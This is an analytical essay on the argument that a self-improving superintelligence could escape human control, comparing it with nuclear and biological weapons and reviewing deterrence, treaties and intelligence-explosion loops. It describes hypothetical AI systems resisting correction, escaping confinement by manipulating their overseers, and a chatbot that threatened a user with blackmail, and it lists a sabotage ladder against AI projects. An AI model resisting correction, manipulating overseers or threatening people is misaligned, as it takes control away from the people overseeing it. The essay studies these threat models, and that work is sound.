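# Loss of control to an unbounded intelligence: the argument, the comparison with nuclear weapons, and the objections

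## The argument and its premises

Since the early years of computing, some researchers have worried that people could build a machine more intelligent than themselves and then fail to keep control of it. Today the worry is mainly about superintelligence, an artificial intelligence (AI) system that would far exceed the best humans at nearly all cognitive tasks and that nobody has yet built. Some people who share this worry also argue that AI differs in kind from every weapon, including nuclear weapons. They point out that a nuclear bomb has a limited effect and that a human must decide to use it. An AI that can improve itself, they argue, might eventually exceed all human power, and people would then be unable to stop it.

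That conclusion rests on five premises:

1. AI systems can take over the work of improving AI.
2. Intelligence has no ceiling near the human level.
3. Enough extra intelligence gives a system more power than humanity holds.
4. Such a system would pursue aims of its own and resist correction.
5. No means of human control would then work.

If all five premises hold, the danger differs from that of nuclear weapons because it has no fixed size and no person has to decide to set it off.

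Premises 1 and 2 lead from today's systems to a superintelligence. A self-improvement loop occurs when AI systems help build better AI systems, which then do the same work better or faster. Premise 1 is that this loop can run, and premise 2 is that it does not stall at about the level of the best human researchers, where a sceptic might expect it to. Premise 3 connects intelligence to power, meaning the ability to bring about outcomes in the world against opposition. This differs from the ability to solve problems, and many brilliant people have had very little power. Premise 4 concerns motive. Without it, the superintelligence would be an extremely powerful instrument whose danger depends on whoever holds it, as a warhead's does. Premise 5 rules out the possibility of a rescue.

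The argument can hold without premise 1, because human researchers might still reach superintelligence by their own efforts, only more slowly. Premises 3 and 5 are both essential, because a system that people could overpower or switch off would be a familiar kind of hazard, however intelligent it was.

### What counts as losing control

People use "loss of control" for anything from a misbehaving program to the end of human self-government. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) defines a loss of control scenario as one in which at least one general-purpose AI system has come to "operate outside of anyone's control", and regaining control is "either extremely costly or impossible". Other researchers have adopted this definition. The report is a survey of the science that grew out of the 2023 AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park and drew on more than 100 experts.

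The previous year's edition ended slightly differently, with "no clear path to regaining control", as quoted in *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control* (2025). *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) keeps that older phrase. The newer edition's wording explicitly allows for cases in which people regain control at extreme cost. *AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (2026), a paper on how to respond to such emergencies, bases its whole scheme on the distinction between "extremely costly" and "impossible". Premise 5 concerns only the impossible cases.

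The EU's Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI sets a lower bar. It refers to humans losing the ability to "reliably direct, modify, or shut down a model", and does not require that recovery be difficult. *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (Uuk, Koivula and colleagues, 2026) reports a three-step scale of severity from earlier work by Stix and others: "deviation" (little harm, easy to interrupt), "bounded loss of control" (serious harm that people can still interrupt) and "strict loss of control" (serious harm that people can hardly interrupt). "Bounded" here refers to how long the loss of control lasts, not to limits on intelligence.

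Loss of control can also be sudden or gradual. In a sudden loss, one system or a group of systems defeats human oversight in a short, decisive episode. The five premises mostly describe this case, and the usual reason for expecting it is a fast self-improvement loop. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) describes gradual loss as a build-up of lesser disruptions that weakens society's resilience until a critical event brings on a catastrophe. In the paper's worked example, people lose their jobs to AI and eventually cannot afford what they need to live. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (2026) describes the gradual path as an accumulation of small delegations to AI, many of them rational for the person or firm that makes them. Researchers call this "gradual disempowerment".

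Bengio and colleagues call a loss of control active when the AI systems themselves undermine oversight, and passive when people come to rely on AI so heavily that their control lapses. Their chapter on loss of control deals with active cases. Uuk and colleagues focus more narrowly on systems that seek power without any human having intended it, while the *Singapore Consensus* covers both active and passive loss. Active loss is often sudden and passive loss is often gradual, but a system could also weaken oversight in small steps over years.

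The passive, gradual route needs neither premise 1 nor premise 4. Nobody has to automate AI research for it, and no machine has to want anything. Someone who refuted the five-premise argument completely would still have that other path to deal with. (There is also a deliberate path. Bengio and colleagues mention people who might direct an AI system to undermine human control, out of malice or because they think that humans ought to have less of it.)

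Bengio and colleagues name three conditions for active loss of control: the system has sufficient capabilities, it has a propensity to use them harmfully, and people deploy it where it has the access and opportunity to do harm. Premises 1 to 3 are mostly about capability and premise 4 is about propensity, but no premise covers deployment. Proponents seem to assume either that competition will lead somebody to deploy the system or that a sufficiently capable system will escape on its own.

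### Three senses of "unbounded"

The word "unbounded" often turns up in statements of the argument, and it can mean three quite separate things.

Intelligence can be unbounded in level, meaning that for any system, a more intelligent one is possible. Noughts and crosses, by contrast, has a point of perfect play: two careful players always draw, and more intelligence would not improve on that. If intelligence is unbounded in level, thinking in general has no such point. Premise 2 requires only a weaker claim, that the maximum, if there is one, lies well above the human level.

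Growth can be unbounded in the sense that it needs no further human input. For example, an AI system might design its successor, which designs the next, with nobody choosing the experiments or approving the results. A laboratory where AI writes nearly all the code may move very fast, but its growth still depends on people if progress stops when the engineers go home. Premise 1 uses "unbounded" to describe this kind of growth, and it uses "take over" strictly, so AI that only makes human researchers more productive does not qualify.

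Finally, a system can be unbounded in scope, with no restriction on its tasks or actions. An AI agent with an internet connection, rented computing power and authority to run code and make payments comes fairly close, while a chess computer does not, however well it plays. Premises 3 and 5 depend on scope, because more intelligence brings more power only if the system can act on what it works out, and control fails only if people cannot confine what it does.

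Premise 4 uses none of the three. A system of modest ability that its developers restart every evening could still have aims nobody intended. Bengio and colleagues cite an early version of a well-known chatbot that threatened a user with blackmail, and no one would have called that chatbot unbounded in any sense.

Real systems can also have one of these three properties without the others. *The Problem* (MIRI, 2024) reports that AlphaGo Zero, a program for the board game Go, went from knowing nothing about the game to playing better than any human in three days. Its growth over those three days needed no human games or strategy, but its scope was limited to Go and it could do nothing except place stones. So evidence that AI is unbounded in one sense is not evidence that it is unbounded in the others. A company might one day run a self-improvement loop with no human input inside a sealed data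 centre, and whether the data centre would stay sealed is a separate question.

### Turing, Good and Vinge

The parts of the argument are older than the technology. In 1951 Alan Turing, the British mathematician and a founder of computer science, remarked that people should expect machines to take control at some stage. He referred to Samuel Butler's 1872 novel *Erewhon*, although *AI Loss of Control Incident Management* notes that the machines in the novel never do take control. *Is There Danger Ahead With AI?* (Wilks, 2019) quotes another of Turing's remarks from 1951, in which he suggested that people might keep the machines subservient by "turning off the power at strategic moments". Even then, he thought, the species would feel greatly humbled. Turing evidently thought that switching the machines off might at least be possible, so his version lacks premise 5.

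The idea of a self-improvement loop comes from I. J. Good, a British statistician. *Speculations on perceptrons and other automata* (Good, 1959) already outlines how people could put a good enough machine to work designing a better one, leading to an "explosion". Good thought the outcome might be a utopia or the extermination of the human race, depending on how the machines handled the problem. He wrote that the important thing was to give them the aim of serving human beings.

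His better-known statement is in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, which most later writers date to 1965, though some catalogues list it as 1966. Good (1966) defines an ultraintelligent machine as one that can "far surpass all the intellectual activities of any man however clever". Since designing machines is one of those activities, an ultraintelligent machine could design better machines. There would then be an "intelligence explosion", and human intelligence would fall far behind. The first such machine would be the last invention people ever need to make, so long as it is "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control".

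That last clause changes the meaning of the passage a good deal, and people who quote the passage often cut it. An article on Gizmodo complains about this, and also about the omission of the paper's opening sentence, in which Good declares that human survival depends on building an ultraintelligent machine early. Good was recommending that the machine be built, but he made its benefits conditional on control. He hoped to learn the method of control from the machine itself, which presupposes that premise 4 is false of at least the first machine. He was more reticent about the later machines, writing that other machines would design them all and declining to guess on what principles.

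The mathematician and science-fiction writer Vernor Vinge predicted "an exponential runaway beyond any hope of control" in *The Coming Technological Singularity* (1993), a paper for a NASA-sponsored symposium. He quoted Good's passage, including the condition that the machine be docile, but objected that Good had not followed the thought through. He argued that such a machine would be no more humanity's tool than humans are the tools of rabbits.

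Vinge also gave reasons for premise 5. To argue that confinement would fail, he described a person locked in a house, with a narrow data link to masters who think a million times more slowly. Over some years of the prisoner's own time, he argued, the prisoner could surely come up with "helpful advice" that happened to set them free. He thought that building rules into the machine's mind would fail too, because rules strict enough to be safe would make the machine less able than an unrestricted rival, and competition would favour the rival. He also argued that competition would make the whole development impossible to prevent. Even if every government in the world were in deadly fear of it, the economic and military advantages would still lead somebody to pursue it. The five premises leave this assumption about deployment unstated. Vinge did allow that people have some freedom to set the starting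 conditions. He said he would be surprised if greater-than-human intelligence arrived before 2005 or after 2030.

### Who holds the argument now, and who rejects it

The most uncompromising current version comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American non-profit. MIRI holds that if researchers build superintelligence with anything like present methods, the expected outcome is human extinction. Its argument is similar to the five premises: AI can surpass the human level, a superintelligence would very probably be goal-directed and have the wrong goals, and building one with the wrong goals would be lethal. MIRI treats the self-improvement loop as only one of several reasons to expect AI to pass the human level quickly. It also holds that a sufficiently aggressive policy response could still avert the catastrophe, so its pessimism is about controlling such a system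 once it exists.

MIRI defines superintelligence as AI that substantially surpasses humans in all capacities, "including economic, scientific, and military ones". Including economic and military capacity makes much of premise 3 true by definition. A definition in terms of cognitive tasks, like Good's, keeps the step from intelligence to power explicit.

Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two of the most cited scientists in the field, are the best-known academics among those worried about AI. MIRI quotes Hinton as putting the chance that AI wipes out humanity within 20 years at 10%, and as saying in April 2024 that he actually thought the existential risk was above 50%. Both figures are far from certainty, and someone who gives the lower one presumably doubts at least one premise or expects the catastrophe later. Bengio chairs the *International AI Safety Report*, which does not necessarily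 represent his own views. Both men signed the Center for AI Safety's one-sentence statement, which ranks the risk of extinction from AI as a global priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war. A signatory need not believe the stronger claim that AI differs in kind from nuclear war. Max Tegmark, a physicist at MIT and a founder of the Future of Life Institute, also argues that superintelligence threatens human control.

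Opponents dispute different parts of the argument. The philosopher John Searle and the physicist Roger Penrose, whom Vinge cited in 1993, argued against the possibility of machine minds. Jeff Hawkins, a computer designer turned neuroscientist, accepts that machines might improve themselves but expects them to run into limits on how large and fast computers can be. Bengio and colleagues report that some experts find catastrophic loss of control implausible because they think AI systems will never develop the necessary capabilities, and others because they think monitoring will catch dangerous behaviour in time. The second group concedes a great deal about capability but rejects premise 5. Other people take the danger seriously and draw a practical conclusion from it. Mustafa Suleyman of Microsoft, for example, rejects building an "unbounded" superintelligence.

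## How far the comparison with nuclear weapons holds

The claim that AI differs in kind from nuclear weapons starts from the idea that a bomb has a limited effect, which is true of any particular bomb but less clearly true of bombs in general.

### What limits a bomb

A fission bomb gets its energy from splitting heavy atoms, usually uranium-235 or plutonium-239. A neutron hits a nucleus and splits it, which releases energy and two or three more neutrons. Some of these escape through the surface of the material, and others split further nuclei. The multiplication factor, k, is the average number of new fissions that each fission causes. The reaction dies out if k is below 1 and grows if k is above 1. After g generations, a single fission has led to k^g new ones.

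If each fission causes two more (k = 2), eighty generations produce about 2.4 × 10^24 fissions, roughly the number of atoms in a kilogram of uranium-235. A generation lasts around ten billionths of a second, so the whole sequence takes less than a millionth of a second. Since each generation is twice the size of the one before, the last seven release about 99% of the energy.

The same energy ends the reaction by heating the core and driving it apart. As the atoms spread out, more neutrons escape before they can split another atom, and k soon falls below 1 with most of the fuel still unused. A kilogram of uranium that fissions completely releases about as much energy as 17,000 to 18,000 tonnes of TNT. The Hiroshima bomb held about 64 kilograms of uranium, of which less than one kilogram fissioned, and its yield was about 15 kilotons (15,000 tonnes of TNT). The chain reaction amplifies itself,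 but it also scatters the fuel it depends on and cannot gather more.

Designers cannot get around this just by adding fuel, because too much fissile material in one place starts to react too early. The largest pure fission bomb the United States tested, in 1952, yielded about 500 kilotons.

Thermonuclear weapons avoid that ceiling by working in stages. A fission explosion compresses and ignites a separate package of fusion fuel, and that stage can ignite a larger one. The largest bomb ever tested, a Soviet device of 1961, yielded about 50 megatons (millions of tonnes of TNT), over 3,000 times the yield of the Hiroshima bomb. Its designers had reduced its yield from about 100 megatons, partly to limit the fallout. Staged designs have no known maximum yield. In 1954 Edward Teller's weapons laboratory at Livermore, California, proposed a device of 10,000 megatons. Nobody built it, and there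 was little military reason to, since the radius of blast damage grows only with the cube root of the yield. A bomb a thousand times as powerful destroys buildings out to about ten times the distance.

Nuclear weapons may well be unbounded in level, in the sense that for any bomb a bigger one is possible. But their power does not grow without human input. People have to design, build and install every stage, and a 50-megaton bomb cannot turn itself into a 100-megaton one. Nuclear weapons therefore differ from AI more in how the danger grows than in how large a single explosion can be.

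### Two different nuclear analogies

Some people who worry about AI compare it to nuclear physics, which can be confusing when they also stress how different AI is. In *AI and the Big Nuclear Discontinuity*, Grace (2015) separates two analogies that readers easily mix up. She wrote it for AI Impacts, a research project on the future of AI.

One analogy is with criticality. As people add fissile material to a pile, little happens until it reaches a critical mass, and then the reaction runs much faster than people assembled the pile. AI research may be similar, with little sign of trouble until AI systems are good enough at improving AI, after which progress becomes too fast for the people who started it to keep up.

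The other comparison is with the jump in explosive power that nuclear weapons brought. In 1940 nobody had made an explosive twice as effective as TNT. The best explosive of 1945 was 4,500 times as potent as TNT, and by 1960 the best was 5 million times as potent. This history suggests, but does not show, that AI will also arrive as a sudden leap over everything before it.

Grace argues that nuclear weapons brought a jump in explosive power because nuclear reactions release far more energy than chemical ones and nothing in nature falls in between. She sees no obvious equivalent of that gap in AI. Chain reactions cannot explain the jump, since older explosives also worked by chain reaction. Critical mass does not explain it either. Scientists discovered fission only in 1938, and even if bombs had grown gradually in strength from then until 1945, each year would have brought about as much progress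 as a thousand years at the historical rate.

This seems right, and the criticality analogy still describes the self-improvement loop. But a chain reaction also stops. An AI system that improves AI would need chips, electricity and new ideas, and it might run short of any of them. Unlike a mass of uranium, it might also be able to obtain more. We cannot infer from the physics of bombs which of these would happen.

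### The claimed differences

A list attributed to Eliezer Yudkowsky, a founder of MIRI, gives seventeen reasons why artificial general intelligence (AI that can match people across most kinds of thinking) is far more dangerous than nuclear weapons, although its heading describes them as ten obvious reasons.

Several of the entries describe the weapons themselves. Nuclear weapons are not smarter than humanity, and they do not copy or improve themselves. Scientists understand how they work and can calculate the yield before setting one off. Most of the remaining entries describe how people handle the danger. The factories are fairly easy to spot, governments have plans, and no venture-backed companies are competing to build larger private arsenals.

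The entries about human handling matter for policy, but they cannot establish a difference in kind, because all of them could change with circumstances. The Manhattan Project cost more than $20 billion in 2023 money, but the philosopher Nick Bostrom imagines a history in which nuclear weapons were easy to make. In that history the factories would be hard to find and the plans might be useless, but the bomb would be the same kind of weapon.

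The entry about calculation is mostly true. American physicists trusted their work enough that the United States dropped the Hiroshima bomb without first testing its design. They also took seriously the possibility that a first explosion would ignite the atmosphere. *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) recounts that the physicist Arthur Compton set the acceptable risk at three in a million, and that the calculations put the real risk below this. In 1954, however, an American test in the Pacific yielded 15 megatons instead of the expected 6 or so, because the designers had wrongly assumed that one form of lithium in the fuel would contribute very little. Fallout reached inhabited islands and the crew of a Japanese fishing boat.

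AI developers can make some forecasts too. Hendrycks and colleagues cite a correlation of over 95% between the computing power that goes into a model and its performance on standard benchmarks. This helps developers forecast test scores, but they have no comparable method for calculating what a new system will try to do. This difference from nuclear weapons looks real, though it could shrink as the science improves.

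The catalogue also includes the point that a full nuclear exchange would be hard to start by accident, without a human deciding on it. Launching nuclear weapons does require a human decision, but human control over them has still been incomplete, because that decision can rest on a machine's mistake. In September 1983, Stanislav Petrov was on duty at a Soviet early-warning station when the sensors reported five incoming American missiles. He correctly judged it a false alarm and broke protocol by not passing the warning up. Dwarkesh Patel (2026), in *The most important question nobody's asking about AI*, thinks that Soviet leaders would otherwise probably have retaliated and killed hundreds of millions of people. They might have waited for confirmation instead, and nobody can know. If they had launched, they would have based their decision on the sensors' error.

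A nuclear weapon gives power to whoever holds it. Horowitz and Kahn (2025) point out in *Nuclear Non-Proliferation Is the Wrong Framework for AI Governance* that even the oldest and crudest warhead has enormous consequences for a country's position in the world. A superintelligence that its makers could not control would give them no such power, and the physicist Anthony Aguirre claims that it would absorb power instead of granting it. This further difference matters more for strategy than most of Yudkowsky's seventeen, but it depends entirely on premises 4 and 5, since a system that people could control would give its holder power just as a warhead does.

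### A pathogen as a test case

The claim that AI differs in kind from every weapon must hold for biological weapons as well as nuclear weapons. An engineered pathogen is a useful test because several things that are true of nuclear weapons are not true of it.

Hendrycks and colleagues note that biological agents differ from other weapons of mass destruction because they copy themselves, so a small release can grow into a worldwide calamity. They add that the Black Death killed around half of Europe's population without any human engineering. Once someone has released a pathogen, it can spread without any further human decision and can easily infect the people who released it. The attacker cannot predict the death toll nearly as confidently as a bomb designer can.

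An epidemic follows much the same arithmetic as a chain reaction. If each infected person infects more than one other on average, the outbreak grows, and if fewer than one, it shrinks. If each case would cause three more in a population with no immunity, the outbreak starts to shrink once more than two-thirds of people are immune. An epidemic does not blow its fuel apart in the first microsecond, as a bomb does, but it can still run out of people to infect.

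A pathogen also changes, though evolution has no plan. When Australian scientists released the myxoma virus in 1950 to reduce the rabbit population, it killed more than 99% of the rabbits it infected. Selection favoured the strains that spread best, and within a few years milder ones had largely replaced the original because rabbits that lived longer had more time to spread them. Health workers eradicated smallpox by vaccinating people around each outbreak, and the virus could not anticipate this strategy, notice it or work out a way around it.

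| | Nuclear weapon | Engineered pathogen | Superintelligence, as the argument describes it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copies itself | No | Yes | Yes |
| Changes after release | No | Yes, by blind selection | Yes, by design |
| Predictability of effects | High, with some large errors | Low | Very low |
| What ends the process | The core flies apart | Too few susceptible hosts | Unknown |
| Gives power to its holder | Yes | Doubtful | Only if the holder can control it |
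| Plans around opposition | No | No | Yes |

Biological weapons can already replicate, change after release and act without a human trigger, so these properties do not make AI unique. The remaining difference is planning, since a system that could model its opponents, hide from them and prepare for their next move would be new among weapons. For this difference to matter, the system would also have to plan well enough to win and have aims that conflict with ours. The claim of a difference in kind therefore relies on premises 3 and 4, and cannot independently support the argument.

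Someone who doubts those premises could still think AI is extremely dangerous in the way a pathogen is, because a program could copy itself across the internet and do damage without any plan.

### Is a weapon the right comparison at all?

Many critics object that the comparison with nuclear weapons treats AI as a weapon. Horowitz and Kahn argue that AI is a general-purpose technology whose most common uses will be commercial, or military uses other than weapons. By contrast, the most important political use of splitting the atom has been the bomb, and nuclear power supplies less than 10% of the world's energy. They also argue that AI's strategic value varies with how well it performs, as with engines or electricity, whereas a country either has nuclear weapons or does not.

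Patel makes a similar point in reply to people who think the US government should be able to dictate terms to AI companies, as it surely would to a private company that built atomic bombs. He writes that a bomb "does one thing", while AI is closer to industrialisation. The Industrial Revolution made aerial bombing and chemical weapons possible, and free societies responded by restricting particular uses without taking over every factory. He would likewise ban specific destructive uses of AI, such as cyberattacks.

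The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor describe AI as a "normal technology". *AI is Not Normal Technology*, a reply to their essay, quotes them as including transformative technologies such as electricity in that category. The reply concedes that they are probably closer to right than wrong about whether the labour market will be unrecognisable by 2035. But it objects that AI might change what it means to be human more than any earlier technology has, which would make "normal" a strange word for it.

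*Today's AI Threat*, from Stanford's Center for International Security and Cooperation, warns that equating AI with a nuclear attack could bring back the all-or-nothing thinking that drove some of the most dangerous dynamics of the arms race. Its subtitle suggests that nuclear winter is a better comparison than nuclear war.

These critics are closer to Yudkowsky than they may seem, since they all think that AI is unlike a nuclear weapon. The critics mainly object to policies borrowed from the nuclear age, and they mostly discuss AI as it is now or will be fairly soon. Horowitz and Kahn allow that a breakthrough in superintelligence might give its creator a lasting advantage, though they call the concept ambiguous and unproven. Patel calls the development of superintelligence "a terrifying, unprecedented thing" and says no institution is qualified to manage it.

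Being general-purpose does not make a technology safe, either. A system that can do almost anything is closer to being unbounded in scope, as premises 3 and 5 require. Electricity is also general-purpose, but it cannot outwit people. The comparison with electricity or industry is therefore reassuring only if AI remains a tool that people direct, which would contradict premise 4. Patel's ban on destructive uses also depends on people directing AI. It works against a person who would launch a cyberattack, but much less well against a system that launches one without being asked.

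Other critics stress how widely AI development has spread. Klyman and Piliero (2024), in *AI and the A-bomb*, report that firms built 51 notable machine learning models in 2023 and governments built two. In their account, a fairly clear line separates nuclear energy from nuclear weapons, because a country can run power reactors without enriching uranium to bomb grade or extracting plutonium. AI has no such line, they argue, because a system that helps chemists find new drugs might also help a terrorist make a neurotoxin. A warhead is also hard to move across a border unnoticed, while anyone can copy a model once its developer has released it.

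This is a strong objection to copying nuclear arms control, but if anything it supports the argument about losing control, since a widely held technology is harder to stop. The comparison also overstates the success of nuclear arms control, since nine countries now have nuclear weapons. Klyman and Piliero do identify one helpful similarity, which is that both technologies need scarce physical inputs. In 2024, the United States and China controlled more than two-thirds of the world's computing power for AI.

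### Deterring a technology

Nuclear strategy has relied heavily on deterrence. Under mutual assured destruction (MAD), each side refrains from attacking because the other could destroy it in return. Deterrence requires an opponent who makes decisions and has something to lose, so it cannot work against an epidemic. If the danger from AI comes from the technology itself and not from its owner, there might seem to be no one to deter.

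Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang propose deterring states while they are still developing the AI. Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, Schmidt used to run Google, and Wang headed the data company Scale AI when they wrote the paper. Under their scheme, called Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), a state that makes an aggressive bid for AI dominance should expect its rivals to sabotage the project before it succeeds.

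They argue that if one country races towards superintelligence and loses control of the system, every other country is in danger. If it keeps control, its rivals face an opponent with overwhelming power. Other countries have a reason to intervene in either case, so they do not need to agree on how likely a loss of control is. This is a strength of the proposal, because a government that rejects all five premises could still take part for ordinary reasons of national security.

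The methods form a ladder of escalation:

1. Spying on the developers' communications, devices and facilities.
2. Covert sabotage, such as tampering with training so that the finished system performs poorly.
3. Open cyberattacks on data centres or the power plants that supply them.
4. Physical attacks on the same targets.
5. Wider hostilities, including threats to assets that have nothing to do with AI.

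Hendrycks and colleagues think states would seldom need physical attacks. They argue that even a determined state could not protect itself well. Burying a data centre might make construction take three to five times as long and raise the cost to hundreds of billions of dollars. The project would still be vulnerable to hackers and disloyal staff.

*Superintelligence Strategy* claims that the AI powers are already in a standoff it calls mutual assured AI malfunction (MAIM), in which each can sabotage a rival's bid for dominance, but that the standoff needs upkeep. It recommends that governments make clear to one another how they would escalate, build large data centres away from cities and allow inspections, so that nobody attacks a facility that only runs consumer services. It also favours understandings against fortifying data centres, similar to the 1972 treaty in which the United States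 and the Soviet Union limited missile defences and so kept both sides vulnerable. The paper intends the standoff to buy time rather than last for decades.

MAD deters both sides from using weapons they already have, and it can keep working for fifty years while the missiles sit in their silos. MAIM has to deter people from completing an uncontrollable superintelligence, because once one exists, threatening its makers achieves nothing. A system with aims would have something to lose, so the threat could be directed at the system instead, but under premise 3 it would have more power than the people making the threat. Deterrence can therefore help with this kind of danger only while humans can still decide whether to complete the system, and only if their rivals can tell when they are making that decision.

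In *On MAIM and Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz doubts that states could deter each other through Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM). For MAIM to work, a state must believe that some rival takes superintelligence seriously and would act to stop it, and that the action would either succeed or lead to total war. Superintelligence is much harder to define and recognise than a bomb. Even with bombs, he notes, North Korea correctly gambled that nobody would escalate far enough to stop it. States might fail to see what a rival was doing, or see it and not dare to act.

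Mowshowitz also doubts that limited sabotage would achieve much. Developers keep backups, AI systems may take over error-checking from people whom a spy could bribe, and cyber defences will probably improve as the stakes rise. An attack might cause only a few months' delay. A missile strike on data centres could lead to full-scale war. He still thinks it is important to have the option. He mainly disputes the claim that MAIM is the default, and on that point his argument seems stronger. The paper shows that rivals would have strong motives to intervene, but not that they would do so in time.

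Competition also discourages caution. Hendrycks and colleagues fear that, rather than fall behind, officials in a race might accept a double-digit percentage risk of losing control, a risk tens of thousands of times Compton's three in a million. They say that even with the best existing safeguards, handing AI research over to AI systems at full speed would probably lead to a loss of control. By their own account, much depends on whether the threat of sabotage is believed.

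The second part of their strategy is to keep advanced AI from terrorists and small hostile states by controlling AI chips much as governments control enriched uranium. Horowitz and Kahn reply that AI has no true counterpart to uranium. Smugglers have already brought advanced chips into China, other countries may in time learn to make them, and better algorithms reduce the number of chips a developer needs. They think export controls can delay the spread of advanced AI but not stop it. If they are right, deterrence will get harder as more developers emerge, because there will be more projects to find and threaten.

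### Treaty proposals and the US–China talks

States could instead agree not to build superintelligence. Yudkowsky proposed an especially severe version of this in *Pausing AI Developments Isn't Enough*, a 2023 article for Time. He argued that making superhuman AI safe could easily take thirty years and that humanity would not get a second try. He wanted international limits on large training runs and would accept some risk of nuclear exchange to enforce them. Vice's *AI Theorist Says Nuclear War Preferable to Developing Advanced AI* read this as a willingness to accept a full exchange that would kill billions, which goes further than accepting some risk of one. Vice objected that he would accept devastation on that scale to prevent something he only fears.

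In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute published a much shorter and milder text, the Statement on Superintelligence. It calls for a prohibition on developing superintelligence until there is strong public support and broad scientific consensus that developers can do it safely and controllably. Hinton and Bengio signed it. The statement does not specify who would verify the prohibition or what would happen to a country that broke it.

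Hendrycks and colleagues argue that a moratorium treaty with no threat of force behind it would fail. Armed forces want many of the capabilities it would forbid, and without verification each side would suspect the other of carrying on in secret. They also oppose a government crash programme for superintelligence, because satellites could easily spot it and it would invite a pre-emptive attack.

Klyman and Piliero argue that governments should regulate behaviour where they cannot contain the technology. The United States and the Soviet Union agreed on rules for dangerous manoeuvres at sea without giving up any ships, and a similar agreement might require states to give notice of AI incidents or the start of large training runs. The United States also shared technology for the electronic locks that prevent unauthorised people from using a nuclear weapon. Jason Matheny, a former US deputy national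 security adviser, has called for an equivalent for AI that countries would want their competitors to have. A lock for a superintelligence would be harder to design because it would have to restrain the system itself as well as keep unauthorised people out.

Horowitz and Kahn prefer standards bodies like those for aviation and telecommunications. Such bodies suit the ordinary hazards of AI, but they seem unlikely to stop a government that thinks it is months away from a decisive lead. Some people doubt that a lead for one side is desirable. On the Council on Foreign Relations' *The AI Trilemma*, the writer Sebastian Mallaby suggests that somewhat stronger Chinese AI might be stabilising, because the only country to have dropped atomic bombs in war did so when no other country had them. But that argument is about how the owners of weapons behave, and a second uncontrollable AI system would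 not balance the first.

As of early October 2026, no treaty limits the development of superintelligence. In November 2024 Joe Biden and Xi Jinping affirmed that humans, not AI, should control the decision to use nuclear weapons, but this does not limit the development of AI itself. Axios reported in September 2026 that the United States and China had agreed, after a summit between Donald Trump and Xi, to set up a channel for AI incidents and a dialogue on superintelligence. The next exchange is due by November.

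## How the self-improvement loop would work

Deterrence and treaties can help only if governments have time to notice a project and respond to it. The time available depends largely on whether the self-improvement loop would keep speeding up, settle at a steady pace or slow to a stop.

*What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026) describes a two-step loop in AI research and development (R&D). Its co-authors include Hinton, Bengio and staff of OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft. The paper defines an intelligence explosion as AI-driven progress that compresses years of advances into months or less.

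In the first step, AI systems enlarge the effective research workforce, which is total research labour expressed as an equivalent number of human researchers. Developers can run many copies of a system at once, and each copy may work faster than a person. Chan and colleagues estimate that OpenAI's computing power alone could supply the equivalent of 20 million researchers. It is enough to generate about ten trillion tokens (fragments of text) a day, and a model uses roughly half a million tokens on a task that takes a human researcher a working day. The estimate could be wrong by a factor of ten either way, and it assumes that expert-level systems will cost about as much to run as today's.

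In the second step, this workforce builds better AI. It might find a training method that needs less computing power, produce better training data or get better results from a finished model. The next generation is then more capable or cheaper to run, so the workforce grows again and the first step repeats.

Counting copies as researchers is questionable. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli, 2026) points out that if researchers were interchangeable, some number of first-year computer science students would do better research than Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's original GPT models. Chan and colleagues acknowledge the problem. The problem makes 20 million copies sound less impressive, but it also means that a gain in ability could be worth more than any number of extra copies.

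A much larger workforce would speed up research even if the results did nothing to enlarge or improve that workforce. But progress would not necessarily keep accelerating after that.

### Software, chips and factories

Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill (2025), in *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion*, separate three loops, which differ mainly in how long each turn takes.

In the software loop, AI systems improve algorithms, training data and techniques for getting more out of a trained model. The main delay is training a new leading model, which takes about three months, although developers can improve a finished model much faster.

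In the chip-design loop (Davidson and colleagues call it the chip technology loop), AI does the research now done by companies such as NVIDIA, which designs chips; TSMC, which makes them; and ASML, which builds the machines that print them. Factories can start printing a new design within weeks, but matching the number of existing chips might take about a year. Some improvements also require changes to the factories first.

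In the chip-production loop, AI and robots mine and transport the raw materials, and build and run the factories. A new factory takes years to build.

Davidson and colleagues expect AI to automate software research first, because the work is entirely virtual and AI companies have direct access to their own workflows and can generate the data they need. They expect chips to come later. Much of the chip industry's knowledge passes from one specialist to another, and testing a new manufacturing process requires physical experiments. Chip production also needs advanced robots, which have progressed relatively slowly.

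Diminishing returns may affect the slower loops less. If robots can build every part of a robot factory, twice as many robots can build about twice as many more, as long as raw materials last. So even if the software loop peters out, a slow industrial explosion could still gather speed over years. People would have much more warning of that, because new chip factories, unlike better training algorithms, are visible in satellite images.

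In *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) describe a financial loop in which better AI earns more revenue, which pays for more chips and data, which produce better AI. They consider it self-evident that this already happens within individual firms. This loop could accelerate progress even if the software loop were weak, but for now it depends on human customers and investors.

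### What works against the loop

Chan and colleagues list four frictions that might slow the loop or stop it.

Diminishing returns could slow the loop. Researchers can discover each idea only once, and they tend to find the easy ones first. Tadepalli gives two examples of easy gains that AI developers have already used up: removing duplicated text from training data, and correcting the balance between model size and the amount of training data. In fields such as agriculture and drug development, sustaining the same rate of progress has taken far more researchers over time. A bigger workforce also wastes more effort, because researchers working in parallel may duplicate each other's work.

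Research also requires compute (computing power) and data. A laboratory needs compute both to test ideas and to run its AI workforce. If researchers can learn little from small experiments about how a method will perform in a very large model, they have to enlarge the experiments as the models grow, and can run fewer of them on a fixed stock of chips. More efficient algorithms do not solve this by themselves. They reduce the compute each experiment needs, but they improve the training of the leading models by the same proportion, so the experiments have to grow to keep up. However, researchers can already extrapolate some results from very small models, and they may get better at it.

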